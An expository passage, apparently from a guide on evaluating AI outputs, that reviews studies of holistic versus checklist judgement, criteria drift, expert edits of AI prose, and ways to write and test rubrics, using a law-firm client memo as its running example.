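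Sadler proposes a demanding test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. The set fails if anyone can find or create an outstanding piece of work that does not excel on every criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality. The client memo from the first example is a piece of the second kind, so its criteria fail the test. An evaluator can turn the test into an exercise by asking a partner to write the worst memo she can that still meets every requirement. Each trick she uses points to a missing criterion.

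Sadler's evidence is informal. He draws on conversations with academics and shows how fixed criteria can fail, but he did not try to measure how often holistic and criterion-by-criterion grades diverge. He also excludes work whose quality consists entirely of measurable performance, such as a technical solution that only has to be correct, efficient and robust.

The main objection to Sadler is that holistic marking can be unfair, because a student can't contest a grade based on something the marker can't name, and that unnamed quality may be a prejudice. Sadler himself lists the problems that researchers have found in holistic marking since the 1920s. Markers are harsher on an average essay after several excellent ones, their knowledge of a student's personality affects the grade, and some show bias by race or gender. He answers that a mark on a single criterion is also a human judgement,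 open to many of the same biases. This is true, but a reader can check a mark for "states whether the company may terminate" against the memo, which isn't possible with an unexplained impression.

An expert's unexplained rejection of an AI output is best treated as a reason to investigate. If other experts who don't know the author object to the same passage, the fault is more likely to be real. If the objection disappears when the evaluator hides that an AI system wrote the output, prejudice is a better explanation. Comparing experts won't detect a prejudice they all share, for instance because they trained at the same firm. Unlike Sadler's markers, evaluators can add an emergent criterion and regrade every output with it, since no student prepared under the old rules.

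### Experienced doctors and the medical checklist

Medical schools have compared checklists with holistic judgement for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and perform a task at each, often interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner ticks off questions and actions on a checklist, gives a global rating of the whole performance, or does both.

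*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared global ratings with checklist scores for 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors. Each carried out two 15-minute psychiatric interviews. The practising doctors received significantly higher global ratings than the students and trainees, but significantly lower checklist scores.

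Experienced doctors probably lose points on checklists because they skip standard questions. A student who has no idea which diagnosis to expect works through all of them and gets a tick for each. An experienced doctor may suspect a diagnosis within minutes and then ask only the questions that could confirm it or rule it out. The doctor loses a point for each skipped question, even if the answer would have changed nothing. An AI system can gain points as the student does, by listing every conceivable risk in a memo.

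However, the study does not show that the shortcuts were good practice. The three groups did not differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy, so the doctors' higher ratings may reflect a more assured manner. With groups of only 14, though, the study could have missed a real difference in accuracy. Doctors also need to ask some questions even when they expect the answer to be no, such as whether a depressed patient has thought about suicide.

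Examiners in the study by Hodges and colleagues gave both a checklist score and a global rating, and filling in a checklist can influence the rating that follows. That influence would probably have made the two scores more alike, so it can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. *The risks of thoroughness* avoided the problem by having examiners assess 39 medical students with checklists and another 57 with only a global rating at each station.

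Later results are more favorable to checklists. In one study, examiners scored internal medicine residents at 27 stations. The residents were in their first to fourth years of training. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. However, these doctors were all still in training, and shortcuts may become common only after years of practice.

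The checklists have changed too. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, describes how examiners have moved from yes/no items towards "key features", the few steps that matter most in a particular case, and towards items that group several related actions. A doctor who skips routine questions loses fewer marks under such a scheme. The law firm could likewise award points for identifying the risk that decides the matter, instead of one point for each risk mentioned.

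### Criteria that change during grading

If experts discover their standards by reading outputs, those standards will change while they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine people who built products with language models. The task was to check the names, such as those of people and companies, that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen used GPT-4 to suggest criteria and write automatic checks for them. The participants graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their grades.

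Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required all extracted names to be proper nouns, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to accept an output if most were. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. One participant said everybody should have to look at 20 examples first.

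The study also shows that people can agree on the wording of a criterion but hold different unstated standards. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the extracted names. One took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which tested only for the hashtag character and therefore matched only the second person's grades.

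Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs. Their study offers thin support for such a general claim, since it observed only nine people in single sessions of about an hour. Most were working on a task somebody else had given them, so they may have been learning the task more than revising settled standards. A specialist with twenty years' experience might change her criteria less.

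Not every change is an improvement. The two participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. One of them also gave bad grades to some outputs they didn't think were bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the grades alone, so it helps to record each change to a criterion, the output that prompted it and the reason.

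A later study offers a way to measure the drift itself. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and each wave included the same control idea. Since the control idea had not changed, any change in a participant's rating of it measured a change in that person's standards. One of the study's two corrections subtracts this change from the participant's second-wave ratings:

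$$\text{corrected rating} = \text{second rating} - (\text{control}_2 - \text{control}_1)$$

Suppose a participant's average rating for the AI ideas rises from 5 to 6.5 and her rating of the control idea rises from 5 to 6. The corrected rating is 5.5, so only a third of the apparent improvement remains. The law firm could make the same correction by putting one of last month's memos back into each new pile. The correction assumes that a person's standards shift equally for all work, and a single control memo can't show whether they do. Partners may also recognise the memo and repeat their earlier grade.

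### What professional writers change in AI prose

Writing is a useful test case because readers often dislike AI prose without being able to point to an error. Chakrabarty first tried writing the experts' standards down as tests. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), he and other colleagues devised 14 yes/no tests of creativity in fiction, and ten creative writers applied them to 48 stories. Stories by professional authors passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by language models. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, reports that models from late 2023 could not apply the tests themselves.

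Such tests can only find faults that somebody has already thought of. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues started from edits instead. They gave eight people with graduate training in creative writing 25 AI-written paragraphs each. The writers rewrote whatever they disliked and described each problem in their own words, which produced about 1,600 edits and 50 different labels. Two of the researchers grouped the labels and kept a category only if at least four writers had contributed to it. Seven remained:

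- clichés
- unnecessary exposition, which spells out what the reader can infer
- purple prose, meaning overly ornate language
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward word choice
- inconsistent tense

In the main study, 18 writers used these categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits and chose "other" only ten times. The most common category was awkward word choice, at 28%, followed by sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%). The proportions were similar for all three models, and the writers' quality scores did not differ significantly between models.

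The models were told to write with originality, simplicity and subtext, and to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Several of the faults that writers corrected therefore explicitly violated the specification, but a checklist item such as "avoids clichés" would be hard to mark without a writer's judgment. Paragraphs that writers rated highly had fewer clichés and awkward words than weak ones, but about as much unnecessary exposition and as little specific detail. An overall score could easily hide these last two faults.

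When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they selected was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same category. All three objected to "numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and rewrote it in different ways, and the third deleted it as unnecessary exposition. For an evaluator, the passages the writers marked are therefore better evidence than the categories they assigned.

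To find out whether the edits improved the paragraphs, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by a writer, and one edited by the model using examples of the writers' edits. Three people ranked each set without knowing which version was which, and nobody saw a paragraph they had edited. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The model's edit usually came in between. Agreement between the rankings was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1.

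The model's edited versions ranked no better when it was given the passages a writer had marked than when it had to find weak passages itself. Apparently, the model had more trouble writing good replacements than finding what to replace. A rubric that identifies a fault may therefore not be enough to teach a system to fix it.

In the ranking, writers preferred other writers' edits, but all the writers came from similar graduate programmes in creative writing. One said he objected to "seemed to" before a verb because many writing teachers had told him to avoid it. That may be a sound rule or the taste of a particular school, and a group that shares the taste can't tell which. Readers with other training would also have to rank the paragraphs to find out.

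### What experts mean by "slop"

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI system. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define it. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, more than any other fault. Seven mentioned factual errors, and seven mentioned repetition. The researchers condensed the answers into seven qualities, which they revised after five professional copy-editors tried them out.

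Three of the copy-editors then each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries. The texts included both human and AI writing. For each text, they first decided whether it was slop and then marked the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that Shaib and colleagues could measure agreement.

The editors mostly marked the same passages but hardly agreed on which texts were slop. In the news articles, between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with the other's, depending on the pair, though these figures aren't corrected for chance. Agreement on whether a text was slop, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is much more common than the other, but Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for that problem,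 reached only 0.21 for the best pair.

They agreed better about some qualities than about others. The table gives Gwet's AC1 for whether a text contained each fault:

| Quality | Typical fault | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.75 |
| Bias | A missing or unsuitable point of view | 0.73 |
| Density | Little substance for the length | 0.55 |
| Coherence | Poorly organised text | 0.51 |
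| Relevance | Content that does not serve the task | 0.24 |
| Tone | Wordy, unnatural or overly formal language | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 |

Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be judged "slop", with a correlation of 0.63. The faults that predicted this judgment varied by type of text. In news articles they included irrelevance, low density and poor tone, while in short answers they were mainly factual errors and poor structure. An evaluator who uses a list of faults drawn from one kind of writing may therefore miss what matters in another.

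Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to three AI models, including GPT-5. The models' verdicts agreed with the editors' no better than chance, but the editors barely agreed with one another, so this alone doesn't make the models worse judges. The models did clearly label fewer texts as slop, between 3% and 8%, while the editors labeled about a third. An AI judge told to look for slop would therefore have missed most of the texts the editors disliked.

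### Prose from newer models

The paragraphs that writers edited came from models released in 2024, and later work suggests that the faults are not permanent. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 expert writers and three language models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The models either worked from the writers' instructions alone or had additional training on an author's complete works. The 28 writers and 131 lay readers then judged the passages without knowing their source. The study concludes that the additional training produced expert-level prose, and it discusses how writers reacted when they learned they had chosen AI writing over human writing. However, a short passage in a borrowed style is easier to write than a whole story, because the original author has already established the voice.

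Current general-purpose models may still explain too much. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares opening chapters by a specialised book-writing model, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using seven measures based on narrative theory. The general models did well on consistency and clarity, but both scored below 8% on leaving the chapter's mystery unresolved, compared with 32.2% for the specialised model. All the models did relatively poorly at giving background information only when the scene needs it, a problem similar to the unnecessary exposition that writers removed in 2024.

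The specialised model's developers chose these measures, so the comparison is weak evidence that their model writes better. Neither study had writers edit the newer models' prose and classify the changes. An evaluator who wants a list of current models' faults would do better to repeat that exercise on new outputs than to use the proportions from 2024.

### Turning "this says nothing" into two criteria

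Suppose the partner writes "this says nothing" beside this paragraph in a client memo: "Early termination may carry legal and commercial risks, which the company should weigh carefully in light of its circumstances." The paragraph is defensible, and a lenient judge would give it the point for "lists the risks of ending the contract."

The evaluator asks her what a better paragraph would contain, and she rewrites it: "If the company stops ordering before the 90-day notice period ends, the supplier can claim about £40,000 under clause 14. Keep ordering until the period is over." Comparing the two versions shows two differences. The original would fit almost any company and any contract, and it leaves the client with nothing to do. That leads to two criteria:

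1. Each risk in the memo is tied to a named clause, date, amount or event in this client's case.
2. For each risk, the memo states what the client should do about it, or that no action is needed.

Two people who have never met the partner could apply these two tests to the original paragraph and would probably agree that it fails both. They could also explain why to the memo's writer, who would have learned little from the comment "this says nothing".

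The criteria still don't cover everything the partner would object to. "Clause 22 requires notices in English, so write the notice in English" satisfies both, but an English company gains nothing from reading it. The partner would object to that sentence because she knows what the client already knows and which risks could affect its decision. A good paragraph can also fail the criteria. A plain statement that the courts rarely enforce a certain kind of penalty may be the most useful sentence in the memo, although it mentions no fact from the client's case.

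The two criteria deal mainly with what Shaib and colleagues call density and leave out much of what they call relevance, on which their editors agreed far less than on density. A third criterion, such as "each risk could change the client's decision", would cover some of what is missing, but only a judge who understands the client's business could apply it. The evaluator can keep the partner's original comment next to the criteria and ask reviewers to repeat it wherever it still applies. A memo that passes both criteria but still receives the comment is the best place to look for the next criterion.

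## Writing criteria and testing them before use

Two lawyers who agree on what makes a good client memo can still write very different rubrics for it. One might write "gives sound advice on termination" and mark it out of five, while the other writes a dozen yes/no items, each about a single clause or date. These choices determine which faults a score can reveal. An evaluator can test a draft rubric with little effort before anyone relies on its scores.

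### General or task-specific criteria

A general criterion, such as "cites the relevant clauses", applies to every memo, while a task-specific one, such as "cites clause 14", applies to one request. The firm needs to write general criteria only once, and they make scores comparable across memos, but they rely on the judge to know what each memo should include. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* contrasts "include all relevant clinical facts" with a criterion that requires guidance on the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg. Only a judge who knows all the relevant facts can apply the general version, but almost anyone can check for the dose. Farrow and colleagues' planted errors showed why this matters, since a criterion can catch a wrong dose only if it states the right one.

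Specific criteria take more work because an expert must write new ones for every task. *FinProBench* reduces this work by sharing criteria among tasks in the same occupation, such as credit analyst. On average, 64.7% of a task's criteria come from the shared list, and the developers estimate that sharing cuts the time to build a rubric from about four hours to 35 minutes.

The shared list comes from at least 20 real documents per occupation. A language model extracts the standards each document follows, and a standard stays on the list if at least 60% of the documents follow it. This rule removes one author's quirks, but it also favours common practice over good practice. If most credit reports contain a page of boilerplate, the boilerplate stays on the list, while a useful habit that only the best fifth of analysts share is left out.

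### Met-or-not marks or graded levels

Met-or-not marks are easier to check and to dispute than a score out of five, but they lose information when an output can be partly right. *FinProBench* includes a graded criterion that gives reports on investment risk one point for each of four measures: volatility, drawdown, Sharpe ratio and beta. A report with three of them gets three points, but a met-or-not rule that required all four would score it the same as a report with none.

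This scale works because each level is defined. A scale of 0 to 4 for "depth of analysis" would leave each judge to decide what a 3 looks like. Graded marks also help only if the scoring preserves them. In its main comparison, *FinProBench* counted a positive criterion as met if a report earned at least half of its points, so a report with two of the four measures received the same credit as one with all four.

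Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used only yes/no criteria in *RubricBench*, their benchmark of rubric-based judging. They acknowledge that such criteria may suit creative writing poorly, because quality there is a matter of degree. For the client memo, yes/no criteria are the better default, with graded levels only where the evaluator can describe each one.

### Rewards and penalties

Suppose the firm wants to discourage invented court cases. If it awards points for "does not cite a non-existent case", a memo that cites nothing earns the points. A penalty for "cites a case that does not exist" avoids this. Penalties suit serious errors that the rubric's author can foresee. *FinProBench* reserves them for catastrophic failures, with a median of three per rubric against 43 criteria in total.

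Negative criteria have two practical drawbacks. Marking one "met" means the memo has the fault, which a judge working through a long list may forget. The list of things a memo should not do also has no natural end. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that writes and revises rubrics automatically, uses only positive criteria for simplicity. That can work if the criteria are specific enough, because a memo that gives the wrong notice period also fails "states that the notice period is 90 days". But positive criteria don't catch a harmful addition to an otherwise complete memo.

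### One requirement per criterion

The criterion "states the notice period and recommends a next step" contains two requirements, so careful judges may disagree on whether a memo that states the notice period but recommends nothing passes. Such criteria were a common source of the wrongly given credit that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Splitting the criterion in two removes the problem.

Tkachenko and colleagues give a short guide to writing criteria. Each criterion should have an explicit pass condition, test one requirement, contain all the information needed to judge it, and make sense without reference to any other criterion. Criteria must be self-contained in their system because the AI judge sees only the response and one criterion, not the original request. For example, the judge can apply "addresses clause 14" but not "addresses the clause the client asked about".

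Criteria can be split too finely. *FinProBench* does not reduce everything to single facts because a complex financial task would then need more than 1,000 items. Some qualities also exist only in the relation between parts. A memo can describe every risk correctly and still make a recommendation that conflicts with them, so "the recommendation is consistent with the risks described" should stay a single criterion. A useful test for whether to split a criterion is whether a memo could satisfy half of it. Splitting also gives a subject more items, and therefore more points, unless the rubric's author adjusts the weights.

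### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example of criteria written by specialists. Its physicians each wrote an average of about 185 criteria for particular health conversations and weighted them by importance. This work puts specific medical knowledge into the criteria, such as which symptom in a given conversation should prompt a hospital visit.

Having experts write a rubric does not guarantee that it is good. Physicians wrote some answers for HealthBench, but Tkachenko and colleagues found that these answers do not score highly on the benchmark's own criteria. The answers may omit important things, or the criteria may require more than a sensible physician would say. The researchers also excluded the chemistry tasks of ProfBench, another benchmark with expert-written rubrics, because some criteria were vague and the required numerical precision was inconsistent.

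Experts can instead review criteria drafted by a model. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 406 professional tasks taken from simulated organisations. A language model drafted each rubric from the task and its source files, and a separate model-based review checked for errors, gaps, overlaps and unjustified restrictions. Then 71 specialists gave feedback on the tasks and rubrics. They could propose to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, and they rated importance as critical (P0), major (P1), minor (P2) or optional (P3). The benchmark has 4,836 criteria, about 12 per task.

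The levels make failures easier to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra satisfied 88.8% of the critical requirements on average, by weight, but missed at least one on 84 of 404 tasks (20.8%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 missed at least one on 41.4% of tasks. A reader who saw only total scores couldn't tell whether a model had missed critical requirements or optional details. However, the specialists judged the tasks and rubrics, not the models' work, so the study does not show that they would have rejected an output for missing a critical requirement or accepted one that met them all.

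Reviewing draft criteria is much less work than writing them from scratch, but a reviewer may correct the criteria in front of her and overlook any that are missing. A partner could reduce this risk by writing down what she expects the memo to contain before she opens the draft rubric.

### How model-written rubrics compare

The cheapest option is to leave experts out. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of doing so with 1,147 pairs of responses, each labelled with the response that people preferred. For every instruction, human annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes/no criteria without seeing the responses. An AI judge then tried to identify the preferred response with no rubric, with a rubric a model had written, and with the human one. Its accuracy for four of the seven judges was:

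| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric | Difference between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

The difference was about 27 points for most judges. Without a rubric, DeepSeek was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, because the researchers had looked for misleading pairs, such as those in which the worse response was longer or better formatted.

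A controlled check on 100 randomly chosen pairs of responses shows that the main problem was the rubrics rather than the judges. Two people with experience evaluating language models chose the better response in each pair, using human-written rubrics and, separately, rubrics written by Gemini. Their accuracy was 92.0% with the human rubrics and 61.0% with Gemini's. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% to 54.0%. Accuracy dropped by about the same amount for the people and the model, so the rubrics must account for most of the loss. But nobody tested the two people without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether the generated rubrics misled them or merely failed to help.

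Generated rubrics turn the specification into a checklist even when the specification is faulty. One instruction was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", which can't be answered without an interest rate. The human rubric required a response to notice this and ask for the rate, while the generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that made up a rate of 3% beat one that asked. Generated rubrics did especially badly on requests that a system should refuse, because they listed the requested content as requirements.

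Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% accuracy however many generated rubrics the researchers sampled and combined, up to 32. It reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria chosen at random and 85.3% with eight.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs with misleading surface features and pairs on which AI judges reasoned badly. Their nine annotators had technical backgrounds and experience of evaluating AI, but were not practising lawyers or doctors. Newer methods have not obviously closed the gap, however. *Rubricon*'s software, using GPT-5.1 and two rounds of revision, matched people's preferences on 59.8% of the same benchmark's pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with nearly equal scores.

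*FinProBench* found that models write rubrics that cover more professional standards when the kind of document is familiar. It used models to extract these standards from documents kept out of rubric construction, then checked how many each rubric covered. For 30 occupations whose documents are common on the public internet, rubrics written from the task alone covered 89.2% of the standards, compared with 90.7% for rubrics based on real documents. For 27 more specialised occupations, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%. The comparison could not include standards that don't show up in documents. Still, the results suggest that a firm could let a model draft the rubric for a standard client memo but should supply real examples for an unusual regulatory filing.

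### Common defects in rubrics

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists eight "failure modes" of rubrics. (This is a different team from the Qi and colleagues who re-ran the software fixes.) Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of rubrics from five sources, and GPT-5.2 proposed initial categories. The experts then revised the categories over several rounds, covering 85 rubrics in all, until they found no new kinds of defect. The table illustrates the failure modes with invented criteria for the client memo and gives the percentage of rubrics in which the experts found each defect.

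| Defect | Example | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The advice is clear", with no account of what counts as clear | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | "Accurate, concise and well cited", as one ten-point item | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | "The penalty is calculated correctly", without the right figure | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | "Uses the headings Facts, Law and Analysis", which nobody requested | 63.2% | 20.0% |
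| Missing criteria | No item on whether the company may terminate | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Redundant | "Well written" and "easy to read" as separate items | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Only items that good and bad memos pass alike, such as "discusses the contract" | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten risks", with no check that they matter | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Models tended to write vague or compound criteria, while people's criteria tended to be too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. The percentages could have come from as few as 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, and the two groups were written for different kinds of tasks, so the exact differences deserve little weight. Nearly half of the human-written rubrics lacked a criterion for something the task required, which is a reason to test expert-written rubrics too.

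The defects were modestly associated with bad verdicts. In two collections of model-written rubrics, the rubrics that led an AI judge to disagree with people's preferences averaged 3.66 defects, compared with 3.15 for the others.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* revises the list to nine categories. It separates misaligned criteria, which grade the wrong objective, from rigid ones, which accept only one way of meeting the right objective. The evaluator deletes a misaligned criterion, such as "includes a draft letter to the supplier" when the client never wanted a letter, but rewrites a rigid one, such as "recommends termination in the first sentence", to accept the recommendation anywhere in the first paragraph. The guide also drops "low signal" and adds a category for badly chosen weights, as when a correct file name earns more than the correct recommendation.

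### How well software finds the defects

The experts who built *RIFT* agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. To automate the labeling, Qi, Dickens and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the list of defects and compared its labels with the experts' on 50 rubrics. They measured the match with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and combines the share of the experts' labels that the model found with the share of its own labels that were right.

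The model scored 0.86 for subjective wording, 0.75 for misaligned or rigid criteria and 0.69 for missing ones. It did poorly on ungrounded criteria, scoring 0.44, and correctly identified no hackable rubrics, scoring 0.

The best of these scores is less impressive than it looks. In the comparison of human and model-written rubrics, roughly 73% had subjective wording. If the same was true of the test rubrics, a program that labelled every one "subjective" would find all the cases and be right 73% of the time, for an F1 of

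$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.73}{1 + 0.73} \approx 0.84.$$

The same calculation gives only about 0.54 for misaligned or rigid criteria, so the model's 0.75 there is the stronger result. The score of 0 may come from only a few hackable rubrics. The researchers also picked the detection thresholds that worked best on these same 50 rubrics, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

*The Hitchhikers Guide* describes a test in which researchers planted one defect at a time in expert-written rubrics. They then used a statistical classifier to predict the type of defect from 17 measurements of the rubric, such as how relevant its criteria were to the task. The classifier was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a language model asked directly and 12.5% for guessing. Real rubrics usually have several milder defects at once, which makes their defects harder to identify than those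 in the test.

One measurement, the average relevance of a rubric's items, turned out to be misleading. Merging several criteria into one compound item raised the average, since a compound item touches more of the task, but made the rubric worse. An evaluator who lets software choose the rubric with the most relevant items would end up with compound items, which judges find hard to mark. Software can save an expert time on wording, but she still needs to look for missing criteria and easy ways to cheat.

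### Write an answer that satisfies every criterion

A good way to find criteria missing from a rubric is to write an output that meets all the existing ones and ask an expert what is wrong with it. The writer should try to produce a good output, unlike in the exercise based on Sadler's argument, where a partner writes the worst memo that still passes. The expert should see the request and the output but not the rubric, so that she doesn't focus on the listed items. Any important omission she names is a candidate for a new criterion.

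Tkachenko and colleagues automated this with models in every role, including the expert's. One model writes a response that satisfies every criterion in the current rubric. A second model, given only the task and the response, lists what a high-quality answer would still need. A third step turns relevant omissions into criteria unless the rubric already covers them.

To test whether this step improved the rubrics, the researchers had an AI judge score eight models' responses to each task, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert-written one. They calculated how closely the two resulting rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On average across four benchmarks, the step added about three criteria per rubric and raised agreement from 0.388 to 0.395, a difference that could easily be noise.

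The step before it helped more, raising agreement from 0.362 to 0.388. In that step, one model wrote deliberately bad responses that the rubric might fail to penalise, and another listed their defects. Because the steps always ran in this order, the bad responses may already have exposed omissions in the rubric that the good ones would otherwise have revealed.

Even after two rounds of revision, agreement with the experts' rankings reached only 0.428. A model reviewing the perfect-scoring response has no access to standards that experts have never written down, so *Rubricon* probably understates what a human specialist could find with the test. It gives no evidence of how much more, but its developers recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

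### Check that the rubric separates good work from bad

A rubric should give clearly different scores to outputs that clearly differ in quality. *FinProBench* applies this check while building its rubrics and rewrites any that fail, so it is unsurprising that all 20 published rubrics passed the automatic checks.

Each task in *FinProBench* has a rubric based partly on the real human document for that task, which gives that document an advantage over AI outputs. To compare people with AI agents, the researchers therefore used only criteria drawn from other documents of the same type. The human documents averaged 73.7 points out of 100, and the three agents, Codex, Qoder and Claude Code, averaged 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6. The comparison covered 20 tasks, and the 95% intervals overlap. The human document came first on eight tasks, including any ties, and Claude Code on seven.

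The rubrics may be missing what makes the human work better, or the agents' work may be nearly as good. The study can't distinguish these explanations because all the judges were AI models and no practitioner rated the documents, so the result doesn't show that the rubrics failed. Deliberately spoiled copies are more useful for testing a rubric, because a memo with the wrong notice period is worse than the same memo with the right one, whoever wrote it.

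An evaluator can also test criteria one at a time. Tkachenko and colleagues compare how often responses from a stronger and a weaker model pass each one:

$$\text{edge} = \text{pass rate}_{\text{stronger}} - \text{pass rate}_{\text{weaker}}$$

If 80% of the stronger model's responses pass a criterion and 30% of the weaker model's do, the criterion's edge is 0.5. The software removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, because the weaker model's responses pass them noticeably more often than the stronger model's. It also compares five draft rubrics and chooses the one with the highest average edge, but this raised agreement with expert rankings only from 0.359 to 0.364.

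A good criterion can have a negative edge. This happens, for example, when the stronger model tends to leave out a warning that the weaker one includes. The software will then delete the criterion for that warning, even though it catches a fault in the stronger model. An expert should review criteria with negative edges before anyone removes them.

### Check whether a generated rubric can replace an expert's

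If a model is to write rubrics for hundreds of tasks, the evaluator needs to know whether they do the same job as an expert's. Earlier studies mostly looked for criteria with the same meaning, or checked whether the two rubrics ranked responses alike. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* instead tests whether an improvement on one rubric carries over to the other. A model edits a response, with as few changes as possible, until it passes everything in the generated rubric. The edited response then gets a new score on the expert's rubric. The measure of transfer is

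$$Q = \frac{\text{net number of expert criteria gained}}{\text{expert criteria failed before the edit}}.$$

Suppose a memo fails four of the partner's ten criteria. After a model edits it to satisfy a generated rubric, it fails three, so *Q* is 1/4. The test can also be run in reverse, by editing the memo to fail the generated rubric and counting how many of the partner's criteria it no longer meets.

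The researchers applied this to 105 HealthBench conversations, with answers by GPT-5.6 Terra and rubrics from three models. Editing answers to satisfy rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, did not improve them on the physicians' criteria. Editing them to satisfy rubrics by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 brought a small but statistically significant improvement. In contrast, edits that made answers worse on a generated rubric generally made them substantially worse on the physicians' rubric too.

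A law firm could therefore use generated rubrics to detect a decline in its AI system's memos, but it shouldn't treat a rising score as proof of improvement. The older methods did not reveal this difference. They placed all three models' rubrics in the middle of the scale, mostly without significant differences. The figure for matching meanings was also unstable, falling from about 0.5 to 0.1 when the researchers used a stricter definition of a match. The same caution applies to *RubricBench*'s finding that 54% to 76% of generated criteria matched no human criterion.

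Part of the asymmetry may come from how the answers were edited. Removing one paragraph can make an answer fail several criteria on both rubrics, whereas a minimal addition supplies little more than one missing fact. The physicians' rubrics are also an imperfect standard, since physicians' own answers do not score highly on them. The results come from one set of health questions and mainly one model's answers, so a firm would need to repeat the test on its own memos.

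### Repairing a five-item rubric

Suppose the supply contract lets the company leave without penalty if it gives 90 days' written notice. If the company stops ordering sooner, the supplier can claim about £40,000 under clause 14. A model drafts this rubric for the client memo:

1. The memo is clear and professional.
2. It states the notice period, explains the penalty and recommends a next step.
3. It describes the two leading court decisions correctly.
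4. It lists at least five risks.
5. It uses the headings Facts, Law and Analysis.

Item 1 is subjective, and item 2 combines three requirements. Item 3 is ungrounded because the judge has no correct account of the decisions to check the memo's against. A writer can satisfy item 4 by padding, and item 5 is rigid. No item requires the memo to answer the client's question. The memo that the partner refused to send and her corrected version could both pass all five items.

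She and the evaluator replace the draft with seven items:

1. The first paragraph says that the company can end the contract without penalty by giving 90 days' written notice.
2. The memo advises the company to send the notice before the end of the month.
3. The memo advises the company to keep ordering until the notice period ends.
4. The memo says that stopping sooner would let the supplier claim about £40,000 under clause 14.
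5. The memo's account of the first decision agrees with the partner's summary, which the judge receives with this item.
6. The memo's account of the second decision agrees with the partner's summary, which the judge receives with this item.
7. Penalty: the memo cites a case that is not in the firm's legal database.

The refused memo now fails item 1, and the corrected version passes. This is a weak test because the partner wrote the new criteria with her own corrections in mind. The evaluator has the AI system write six more memos for the same request, asks a second partner to sort them into good and bad before seeing the rubric, and checks whether the rubric scores match his sorting. A copy of the best memo with "90 days" changed to "60 days" should lose a point on item 1.

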